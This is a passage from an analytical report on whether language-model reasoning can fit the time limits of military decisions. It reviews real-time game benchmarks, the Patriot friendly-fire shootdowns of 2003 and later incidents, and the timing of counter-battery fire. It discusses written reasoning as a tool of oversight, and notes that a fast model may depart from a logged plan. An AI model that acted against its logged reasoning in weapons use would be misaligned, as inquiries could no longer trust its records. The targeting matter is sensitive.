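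- AgileThinker runs both models. The slow one keeps reasoning through step after step. Near the end of each step, the fast one reads the latest state and whatever the slow one has written so far, and picks a move. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as time shrank, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder.

The combined design works because much of a half-finished plan remains useful. In one game of Snake, the slow model had predicted that eating the nearest food would lead to a collision a few moves later. The snake had moved since then, but the prediction was still correct, and the fast model steered towards safer food.

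The time limits in this test are generous by military standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a limit of 4,000 tokens gave the model just over three minutes per step, and 32,000 gave it about 25 minutes. On hardware that generates 1,000 tokens per second, the same limits would last 4 and 32 seconds. Wen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a test that used a real clock and allowed six minutes per step. AgileThinker scored 0.88 on the road-crossing task, compared with 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planning agent.

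Running two models also takes more computing power. When the two had to share limited throughput, AgileThinker's road-crossing score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 and its cooking score from 0.92 to 0.85, while its Snake score rose from 0.54 to 0.58. A headquarters with one busy server could probably still use the design, with some loss of quality.

A hard limit on the slow model's reasoning was a poor substitute. The DeepSeek reasoning model scored about 0.01 on average when its reasoning was cut off at 4,000 tokens, while the model without long reasoning averaged 0.39. The cutoff usually left the player with no valid move. Wen and colleagues also tried the budget control built into Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the model often exceeded its budget. A buyer who relies on such a setting should measure how often the model overruns it.

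The combined design is better for oversight than a fast model alone, because the slow model's text is written before the action and contributes to it. But the fast model is instructed to treat that text as a reference, not an order, so an inquiry might find a sound plan in the log and an action that departed from it.

### Writing the instructions in advance

Pan and colleagues moved the slow reasoning out of the game altogether. In their method, which they call TORSI, GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher between games and Jev plays alone. Each round has four steps:

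1. Jev plays ten practice tasks with the clock running, and the software records its failures.
2. The teacher studies the recordings, returns to saved moments in paused or slowed games and tries out other moves.
3. The teacher drafts written instructions, Jev tries them at full speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays ten separate tasks with the new instructions, which replace the old ones only if the average score rises.

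The instructions are short and general. One for Mario is to release the jump button before starting another jump. One for Snake is to keep an escape route open and not chase food into a dead end. After two rounds, Jev's average on unseen test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The whole process cost about $24 in model fees.

The practice mattered more than the reasoning alone. When the teacher wrote instructions from the recordings alone, Jev's average after one round was 13.08, no better than before. The average was 14.14 when only the teacher practiced, 13.07 when only Jev practiced, and 19.35 when both did. The amounts of practice differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a reasoning model cannot work out good rules for a fast model by reasoning alone and has to test them at the speed at which the fast model will use them.

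With this method, military officers and lawyers can read the instructions days before anyone uses them, much as they read standing orders, without adding to the delay in combat. But the instructions do not show why Jev chose a particular action at a particular moment, so they would not satisfy a requirement for written reasoning before each decision. Pan and colleagues also warn that a fast model can apply a mistaken instruction many times before a person steps in.

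The method also needs an environment that the teacher can reset, which is not possible in a war. A simulator could be used instead, but its faults would carry over into the instructions. *System-One RSI* (2026), a later paper on reasoning-guided practice for decision models, reports a related obstacle in live computer services, where logins and lasting changes make large-scale trial and error impractical. It also notes that long prompts or several images can make a decision model several times slower, so a long set of instructions would reduce some of the speed that justified using the model.

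### Training a model under the clock

A model could also learn to decide for itself when to stop reasoning and act. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which is separate from Pan and colleagues' benchmark, lists this as one of three abilities that real-time work requires. The other two are tracking how fresh the information is and choosing an action that will still be useful when it takes effect. Ordinary training does not teach a model when to stop reasoning, because the training tasks pause until the model answers.

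Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road. They made three changes to the usual training. First, the games kept running while the model reasoned. Second, the software inserted each new observation into the model's reasoning as it wrote, so that it could revise its decision partway through. Third, the games started slowly, advancing one step for every 1,600 tokens the model wrote, and sped up over the course of training.

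Across the tested speeds, the model trained under the clock beat the strongest alternative trained without it by an average of 33% on familiar tasks and 55% on a new task in each game. As the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50, it lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks, while a model with ordinary training lost at least 97%. On Snake at the fastest setting, practising with the clock running raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55, the inserted observations raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85.

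A model trained to answer without reasoning did no better than the trained model even at the fastest setting, and on familiar tasks it was 33% behind on average. Fifty tokens is fewer than 40 words and takes half a second to write at 100 tokens per second. This weakens the argument that fast work leaves no time for written reasoning.

Schneider and colleagues also recorded how each model failed. These are the results for the new Frogger task at the fastest setting:

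| Training | Hit while still reasoning | Made a fatal move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no clock | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Under the clock, with a fixed limit per move | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Under the clock, with all three changes | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

With the fixed limit, the model always moved in time, but it usually failed by moving in front of a car instead.

The evidence comes from one small model playing two simple games, with time counted in tokens. Schneider and colleagues measured whether the model won, but not whether an observer could still understand from its hurried reasoning why it chose its moves. A buyer who wants to use the written reasoning for oversight would have to test that separately.

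### From games to weapons

Mistakes in these games have milder consequences than mistakes with weapons. A player who drifts off course in River can steer back a moment later. In Wen and colleagues' road-crossing game, a player hit by a car returns to the start. Pan and colleagues score the furthest point a player reached, so a later crash doesn't lower the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues turned friendly fire off in their shooting game, so shooting a teammate does no damage. A missile crew can rarely correct a launch, and a launch at the wrong aircraft can kill everyone on board.

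The scores therefore understate the harm of a wrong fast answer. In Frogger, the basic crossing earns nothing whether the frog steps in front of a car or is hit while the model is still reasoning. But if a weapon holds fire until it receives an order, a slow model leaves it silent, while a fast and wrong one makes it fire at the wrong target. On that reading, the system in the first row of the Frogger table never shoots, and the one in the second row, which has the higher score, shoots wrongly three times in four.

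As an invented example, suppose a fast model chooses the wrong action in 20 of 100 engagements, while a slow model answers too late in 30 and chooses wrongly in 7 of the other 70. The slow model makes 13 fewer wrong choices but misses 30 chances to act. It is better only if a wrong action does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missed chance (30 ÷ 13). If the two do equal harm, as in Frogger, the fast model is better.

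The ratio varies widely between tasks, and holding fire is a safe default only when nobody is attacking. For a strike on a truck parked among houses, the ratio may be far above 2.3, since the truck may be there tomorrow and the people in the houses cannot be replaced. For a battery with a missile coming straight at it, the ratio could be below one, because a missed chance may kill the crew.

The game results apply best to military actions that are small, frequent and easy to reverse, such as turning a camera or moving a drone to a better viewpoint. For these actions, a quick model that corrects itself often will probably beat a slow one, as it did in the wargame. The results apply least well to a single weapon release. Many other tasks, including the strike planning for which the US Air Force has tried AI, unfold far more slowly than these games.

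The tests are also easier than war in two other ways. Most of these games give the model the state as clean text, while a real system must work from sensor data that arrives late and contains errors. An enemy also has reason to mislead the system and to act in the seconds when it knows the model is reasoning.

A supplier's accuracy on single steps is not enough to judge a model by either, as Chen and colleagues showed by running whole tasks. A buyer would learn more from an engagement simulated in real time, if the results list wrong actions and late ones separately.

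Software can also check, just before an action takes effect, that the facts it relies on are still true. Pan and colleagues do this in Tetris. When an answer arrives, their software tests whether the falling piece can still reach the chosen place, and can query the model again if it cannot. A weapon system could confirm that a truck is still where the model assumed it was. This check would detect that a target had moved during 20 seconds of reasoning, but not that the model had mistaken a bus for a launcher.

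## Air defence: Patriot and massed drone and missile raids

Air defence crews can fail in both of the ways seen in the game tests. They can respond too late to stop a missile, or respond wrongly and shoot down a friendly aircraft. Patriot, the US Army's main surface-to-air missile system, is a useful case because it has long been largely automated, and official inquiries describe what happened when its crews fired at their own side.

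### From detection to firing

An air defence unit works through six steps:

1. **Detect.** The radar sends out pulses, and software separates the echoes of real objects from clutter.
2. **Track.** Software joins successive echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and heading.
3. **Identify.** Software compares the track with stored flight profiles. The unit also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically.
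4. **Rank threats.** Software estimates where and when each hostile object will arrive.
5. **Assign a weapon.** Software matches interceptors to targets.
6. **Fire.** The crew launches, or lets the system launch automatically.

Detection and tracking consist of arithmetic on radar echoes, repeated many times a second, so a language model has little to offer there. Conventional software also carries out most of the later work. Patriot crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

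Researchers are still improving ways to identify and rank targets without language models. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) combines estimates of a track's aircraft type and whether it is attacking. The method classifies a fighter that seems to be attacking as hostile, and an airliner that does not as non-hostile. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) ranks the drones in a swarm by how soon each could reach the protected zone, allowing for sensor uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a program in simulation to choose which drones to intercept first.

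Weapon assignment has well-established algorithms. The usual approach, as Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) explain in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, scores every pairing of an interceptor and a target using a weighted sum of factors such as distance, relative speed and the target's threat level. People choose the weights in advance. The Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, then finds the set of pairings with the lowest total score.

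The pairings of interceptors with targets have to be chosen together. Suppose each pairing has a score, and lower is better. Interceptor A scores 2 against the first target and 3 against the second, while interceptor B scores 3 and 8. If A takes the first target, where its score is best, B is left with the second and the total is 10. If they swap, the total is 6. A system that wrote a separate chain of reasoning for each interceptor could easily miss the swap. An exact assignment algorithm always finds the lowest total, and the number of steps it needs grows with the cube of the number of targets. For 100 targets that means about a million steps, which an ordinary processor finishes in a fraction of a second.

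Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tested a language model on this step. In their simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets. At intervals, software sent the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and current assignments to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which returned a new list of pairings in one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped every target before it reached a protected zone, but the Hungarian algorithm and two other conventional methods did about as well. The test was also easy, because the targets did not evade and the interceptors were already in the air.

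The paper calls the method "reasoning-based" and interpretable, but the prompt instructed the model to return only the list of numbers. In the sample reply, a one-sentence explanation follows the list, but the software discards it. A requirement for written reasoning would rule out this design. Adding that reasoning would also be hard, because assignments in such a system typically change every one or two seconds, and a 20-second chain of reasoning would span 10 to 20 of those updates.

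The case for using language models is stronger in identification, where context matters and the possibilities are harder to list in advance. *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (2025) proposes giving a model a camera image, motion data and background information about each drone, so that it can infer the drone's purpose and suggest a response. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulated game in which teams of language-model agents defended a perimeter. Calls to the model were slow, so the agents made the tactical decisions and fast conventional controllers did the steering.

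The US armed forces have mostly adopted language models for planning and analysis. One programme listed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model for drafting plans and analysing adversaries. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the Department of Defense calls for AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and judging the result.

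### How much time range and speed allow

The time before a threat arrives is its distance when the radar first sees it, divided by its speed. The time available to the crew is shorter, because the interceptor also needs time to fly and must hit the threat some way out. If the launcher stands at the defended site and the threat flies straight at it, then:

time available = (*R* − *d*) ÷ *v* − *d* ÷ *u*

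Here *R* is the distance at which the radar first detects the threat, *d* is the shortest distance from the site at which an interception is still useful, *v* is the threat's speed and *u* is the interceptor's average speed. The figures below are illustrative and assume an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second and must hit the drone at least 2 km from the site, the cruise missile at least 5 km away and the ballistic missile at least 15 km away.

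| Threat | Speed | First seen at | Time to arrival | Time available | Left after 20 s of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 50 m/s | 20 km | 400 s | 358 s | 338 s |
| Cruise missile | 250 m/s | 25 km | 100 s | 75 s | 55 s |
| Ballistic missile | 1,500 m/s | 90 km | 60 s | 35 s | 15 s |

Generating 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second takes 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters against a single drone, but against the ballistic missile it takes up more than half the time available, leaving 15 seconds for tracking, the officer's decision and the launch. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same reasoning takes 2 seconds and would fit in all three cases.

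A person could not read the full text in time in any of these cases. An officer who needs six minutes to read 1,500 words would finish 380 seconds after the drone appeared, 22 seconds after the last useful moment to launch. A check before a single shot therefore has to rely on software or a short summary.

Delay also reduces the number of times a crew can fire at the same target. In the cruise missile example, a crew that fires at once, and again as soon as each interceptor misses, could launch up to seven times in the 75 seconds available. If each launch requires 20 seconds of new reasoning, the crew can launch only twice. Few crews would fire seven interceptors at one missile, but being able to fire a second or third matters a lot because interceptors sometimes miss.

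Better sensors can make up for the time spent on written reasoning. A ground radar detects a low-flying cruise missile late because the curve of the earth hides it. If an aircraft's radar detected the missile 10 km farther out, the crew would gain 40 seconds, twice as long as the reasoning takes.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings.

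The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The inquiry found several failures behind what they saw:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover such weapons from all over the world, and the Tornado fitted them as it began its descent.
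- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault. The likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

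*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) describes a separate US investigation that also blamed the failed IFF and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two Patriot batteries each mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which ordered the launch. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that operators at the command centre made the same mistake. The public summary from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. If all three groups relied on the same kind of software, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it must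 have seemed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, since Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and none caused any damage. But the system's operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need such a design. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile engagement.

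With so many friendly aircraft, even a small error rate is dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms over the campaign and at most nine true ones, so more than four alarms in five would be false. A crew that trusted every alarm would mostly fire at its own side. Patriot's actual record was better, but in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by US units, or 18%.

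Hawley, a US Army researcher, traced the problem to well before the war. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the fault and the Army did not cover it in crew training. That training consisted largely of set drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what the machine recommends, which meant that the person between the software and the launch was inclined to agree with the software.

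The reviews recommended more human control and better information. The Defense Science Board called for a repaired IFF system, safe return corridors for aircraft, better data sharing between air defence units and more operator oversight of major actions. Hawley wanted soldiers, not the software, to make the final decision to fire, and quoted the Board's call for training on confusing and surprising scenarios. The British inquiry's recommendations included research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, and the commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an IFF check after every take-off.

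### Whether written reasoning would have helped

Like the crew, a language model in the Tornado battery would have started from a track that the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile, heading for the battery, with no IFF reply. It could easily have written a clear and sensible argument for firing. The argument would have looked like a second opinion, but it would have rested on the same mistaken label. The crew lacked information, and more reasoning could not have supplied the missing codes or the data link.

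The best counterargument is that a model could have used background knowledge. The Defense Science Board notes that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, so a missing reply was weak evidence that a track was hostile. With this information and the number of friendly aircraft in the air, a model might have written that the track was more likely to be a returning jet with broken equipment than an Iraqi missile. Software could have checked whether the written reasoning considered this possibility before the launch. But the model would also have had to weigh the lives of the crew, who had about a minute before the supposed missile arrived. Nobody has tested how a model would judge such a case.

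The delay might have saved the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The inquiry did not say how long they would have had to wait, so it is unclear whether 20 seconds would have been enough. A simple timer would have produced the same pause without a language model. Against a real anti-radiation missile, the pause would have used up a third of the minute the crew had to respond.

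In a more recent case, there was somewhat more evidence to reason about in writing. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 as it came in to land on a nearby aircraft carrier, and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The ship's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the carrier group in response to its first attack on Houthi targets hours earlier. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's data link had been dropping out, and its IFF was faulty, which the people on watch did not know. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

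Missing information caused much of the trouble here too, but the Navy's investigators held the captain responsible because the decision to shoot was wrong given everything the captain could have known. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they found the shootdown entirely avoidable. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes it to poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. A model with access to the ship's fault log and the carrier's landing schedule could have provided such backup, but only if both records were in the same system, and the ship had failed to pass even the fault reports to its own watch.

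### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that at least four US fighters have been lost to apparent friendly fire in the war with Iran. Three were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service figures also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

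The shooter's identity is less clear. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot launched three missiles at the American jets soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft that same week, so the pilot would have had reason to expect hostile aircraft.

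The fourth jet, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, again after a series of drone and missile attacks. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports a preliminary US finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot was rescued. If the Journal's account of the Kuwait losses is also right, all four jets were shot down by other aircraft rather than by Patriot-style ground batteries.

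These losses all happened while friendly aircraft were flying among enemy drones and missiles, a mixture the Defense Science Board had predicted in 2005. This mixture is a difficult problem for a reasoning requirement, because a buyer might want automatic operation during heavy missile attacks and careful checks when many friendly aircraft are flying, but crews in this war have faced missiles and friendly aircraft at the same time.

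### A hundred tracks in a minute

A raid also tests throughput. Suppose 100 new tracks appear evenly over one minute and the system writes 20 seconds of reasoning about each. By Little's law, the number of chains in progress is:

(100 ÷ 60) × 20 ≈ 33

If the hardware can run only 20 chains at a time, a queue forms. The last track waits 32 seconds, and its answer comes 52 seconds after it appeared. That is soon enough for the cruise missile in the earlier table, which allowed 75 seconds, but not for the ballistic missile, which allowed 35.

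The load rises if the tracks arrive together or the system has to reassess them. If all 100 cross the radar's horizon together, the system has to run 100 chains at once. If it reassesses each of 100 live tracks every 30 seconds to keep up with their movements, it has to run about 67 at once. Faster hardware reduces the load in proportion to the time saved per chain. At 2 seconds per chain, the original raid needs three or four chains at once, which one server could probably handle.

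Routine traffic is a much smaller burden than a raid. The 41,000 coalition flights of 2003 averaged just under one a minute over 30 days, so reasoning about each flight once, for 20 seconds, would have kept a single chain busy about a third of the time. Many batteries would see the same aircraft repeatedly, however, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations in the millions. Even two million observations, at 20 seconds each, would need only about 15 chains running at once on average. Limited computing power is therefore a weak reason to skip written reasoning in quiet periods, when a crew has the most time to wait.

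An operator can also save effort by reasoning only about the doubtful tracks. Ordinary rules can classify an airliner that is on its filed route and gives a correct IFF reply. If that leaves ten doubtful tracks out of 100, the system again needs only three or four chains in progress, even at 20 seconds each. But a misidentified track may not look doubtful. The Tornado met all of the software's criteria for a missile, so a filter that relied on those criteria would have sent it straight to the launch decision.

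### Decisions made before the raid

Many of the decisions that determine who gets shot down are made hours or weeks before the launch. That leaves ample time for 20 seconds, or even 20 minutes, of written reasoning and for officers to read it.

Identification rules are the clearest example. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, and the Patriot software used fixed criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles. Anyone with both the procedures and the criteria could have compared them before the war and found that a jet on a normal descent might match the missile criteria. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, and that planners could have routed aircraft differently if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were. A language model could make this comparison for every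 route and battery without any information from the night of the shootdown, and write out its reasoning for officers to check.

Commanders also set a weapons control status, which tells crews how freely they may fire. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any track it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander usually has minutes or longer to choose, so a model could write out the case for each setting. But a stricter setting might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves, so the rules for self-defence need the same scrutiny.

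Air defence crews also have to ration interceptors. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports that US forces chose not to fire at six Iraqi missiles in 2003 because of where they expected them to land. Software has to predict each landing point within seconds, but people can decide well beforehand which places to defend, how many interceptors to hold back for a second wave and whether a cheap drone is worth an expensive missile. A model can help draft those rules, and conventional software can then apply them at full speed.

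This arrangement provides the written reasoning when people have time to act on it, but it helps only if they do. Tests had revealed Patriot's misclassification problem to the Army years before the invasion of Iraq, but the crews sent there had not been trained to deal with it.

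## Counter-battery fire: answering artillery before it moves

Counter-battery fire, which means attacking the enemy's artillery, has to land before the target leaves, whereas an air defence crew has to act before a threat arrives. A gun gives away its position when it fires, and its crew tries to move before the return fire lands.

Radar or sound sensors detect the shot, and software works out where it came from. Staff on the answering side check that they may fire at that spot, choose a gun or rocket launcher, and make sure no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. The crew then aims and fires. Meanwhile, the crew that fired first shoots its remaining rounds, packs up and drives away.

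### The time budget

For a language model in this process, the time available is whatever the other steps leave over:

time available = *M* − (*L* + *C* + *G* + *F*)

Here *M* is the time from the enemy gun's first shot until it has left, *L* is the time to locate it, *C* is the time for clearance, *G* is the time to lay the answering guns, and *F* is the flight time of the shells.

A 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to reach a target 25 km away, according to *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, an analysis from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Physics fixes that flight time. People must also clear the shot, which takes one to two minutes at best, including checking the detection and sending the order, according to *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), a two-part Lieber Institute article by a US artillery officer.

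The table below uses invented targets and assumes 10 seconds for location, 90 for clearance, 30 for laying and 75 for flight, a total of 205 seconds.

| Target | Time until it has left | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher that fires for 20 s and leaves 60 s later | 80 s | none (125 s too late) |
| Self-propelled gun that fires for 120 s and leaves 90 s later | 210 s | 5 s |
| Towed gun that fires for 120 s and leaves 300 s later | 420 s | 215 s |
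| Dug-in gun that stays | no limit | no limit |

Written reasoning changes the outcome only for the self-propelled gun. The shells would arrive 15 seconds too late with 20 seconds of reasoning, and just in time with two. The rocket launcher would escape even if the model answered instantly and nobody had to clear anything, because locating it and the shells' flight alone take 85 seconds.

Firing from farther away can add as much time as reasoning does. Janes reported that Ukraine's defence minister said the army needs shells that reach at least 30 km, so that crews can fire from outside the zones that enemy drones patrol. At the same average speed, those extra 5 km add 15 seconds of flight.

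### Response times in Ukraine

Earlier in the war, Russian return fire usually took about 30 minutes, but only three to five when a drone was watching the target, according to research by RUSI's Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds cited by 19FortyFive. RUSI gives a similar range for Russian targeting in general, with three minutes as roughly the physical limit, and Defense One (2024) also reported three minutes for some crews. However, *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that some Ukrainian soldiers shelled by the Russians in 2022 remembered a lag of nearly three hours between detection and fire.

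A Ukrainian crew with a towed Bohdana gun needs about six minutes to fire its first shot after receiving coordinates, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *This gun is like a sniper rifle* (2026). A self-propelled Bohdana takes a minute and a half to leave its dugout and get into position, according to United24 Media's *The Precision and Power of the First Ukrainian-Made Artillery System Bohdana*.

Frontliner (2026) describes a crew that clears its firing position in one minute with a Grad, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Towed guns need several minutes and a truck to pull them, according to RUSI's *The Role of Artillery in a War Between Russia and Ukraine*. These guns could easily escape answering fire that took half an hour to arrive, but only Ukraine's most modern self-propelled guns could escape in three to five minutes.

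Drones have since made driving away much less safe. In August 2026, a Russian Lancet, a drone that carries its own warhead, hit that same Grad on its way back from a firing position and wounded two of the crew. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how a reconnaissance drone watches a gun until a Lancet reaches it. They cite LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that counted just over 1,800 Lancet strikes in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery.

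Many crews have responded by staying in place, spreading out their guns, burying them and covering them with branches and nets. The crew of one American-made M109, a gun designed to fire and drive off, can no longer risk leaving its dugout, according to United24 Media's *American Firepower vs Russian Positions*. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Trench Art's *Dug In and Camouflaged, Russian Artillery Is 'Quite Hard to Destroy'* identified 44 towed Russian guns in April 2025 along a front of about 19 km. The operator's team, working with nearby artillery, destroyed eight in 12 days. A Ukrainian battalion commander said in ArmyInform's *We pushed their artillery as far from the front as possible* (2026) that Russian artillery in one sector still consists mainly of towed guns firing from their maximum range.

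A model has as much time as it needs to reason about a gun that stays dug in for days. The difficulty is finding the gun and breaking through its cover. Ukraine's artillery chief said in 2023 that Ukrainian forces try to destroy enemy guns before they fire. The deadline for those strikes is often hours away.

Answering with a drone also allows more time for written reasoning. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover 20 km, and its operator can usually call off the attack until the last moments, whereas a shell can't be recalled once fired. A model could write its reasoning during the drone's flight and still stop the strike.

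### Physics and judgment

Radar and sound sensors can locate the firing point without a language model. A radar tracks the shell along part of its arc, and software extends the curve back to the ground, allowing for gravity, air resistance and wind. Sound sensors at known places pick up the shot at slightly different times, and the gun's position can be calculated from those differences. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so the sound of a gun 10 km away takes about 29 seconds to arrive, longer than 20 seconds of reasoning.

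Aiming the gun that returns fire is also a calculation, and its inputs include the weather, ammunition temperature and barrel wear. Using a language model for it would only add delay and a chance of error.

The choices in between call for more judgment. Someone has to decide which enemy gun to answer first, which unit should fire and with what ammunition, and whether friendly troops or protected sites, such as hospitals, are too close. Ordinary software can do much of this too. Matching units to targets is the same assignment problem as matching interceptors to missiles, and checking whether a firing point is too close to a listed hospital only requires measuring distances.

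A language model could be most useful where the evidence is in words. It could read a patrol's message that it has moved into a village, or a report that an enemy gun is shelling a river crossing full of friendly troops. It could also detect conflicts between reports. RUSI quotes a Ukrainian officer who had seen one of his guns "destroyed" online several times while it was still in service. A model that accepted such reports without checking them would leave a working gun off its list.

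The radar's evidence is also limited. As the Lieber Institute explains, it shows where a weapon was when it fired, but not what is around that location or whether the weapon is still there. Written reasoning that relies on this one location has the same weakness as the Tornado's track in 2003. If the weapon has moved, return fire may hit whoever is there now.

Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that US Army leaders doubted language models were ready for such work because the models could not yet reason about space or follow a situation in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan. Models have improved a great deal since, so the judgment needs retesting.

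Computing power is unlikely to be the bottleneck, because the side returning fire would probably run short of guns first. If all 44 guns in the sector above fired within two minutes, a system that wrote 20 seconds of reasoning about each would be working on about seven at once.

### Project Talon and similar programmes

V Corps, a US Army headquarters that works with NATO allies on the defence of eastern Europe, runs an AI targeting effort called Project Talon. Soldiers of its 41st Field Artillery Brigade used the system in an exercise on 6 March 2026. Blanco (2026) writes in the official account, *AI on the Frontline*, that the system analyses data from many sources in the operations centre and recommends targets, and that a soldier always makes the final decision. Blanco also writes that it drastically shortens the time from detection to firing, but gives no measured time and doesn't say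 what kind of AI the system uses or whether it has a role in counter-battery fire. Talon is therefore not yet evidence for or against written reasoning.

More is public about an earlier trial by the same brigade, which tested CamoGPT, an Army language model, on targeting plans in May 2025. Maxwell, Roger and Davis report in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo* that planners gave the model the expected enemy positions, a list of priority targets, surveillance coverage, ammunition forecasts and the plan of movement. In under five minutes it produced several courses of action (proposed plans for which forces do what, and when). It exposed gaps in surveillance and mistakes in the order of fire. But it could not analyse terrain, and it struggled with badly structured inputs and with the commander's intent.

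Five minutes is quick for a plan that a staff will discuss for hours, but it is longer than the fastest counter-battery loops take. Neither account links CamoGPT to Talon. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Blanco, 2026) reports that a battalion whose officers helped write up the trial was still trying to build a language model into its planning in February 2026.

Other programmes work closer to the moment of firing:

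- In 2020 the head of Army Futures Command said that experiments had cut the time from detection by a satellite or drone to opening fire to "less than 20 seconds", as Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reported.
- In 2024 soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division used Shrike, an app that spots targets from a drone and drafts the request for artillery fire. Air Force Times' *How in-house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024) describes it as drawing on a large language model. That may be loose wording, since spotting a vehicle in a picture is usually a job for image-recognition software.
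- TITAN, a ground station built by the company Palantir, uses machine learning to combine sensor data, and can add other intelligence to a radar's firing point.
- ASTARTE predicts who will be using the airspace, so that staff can clear a path for shells sooner.

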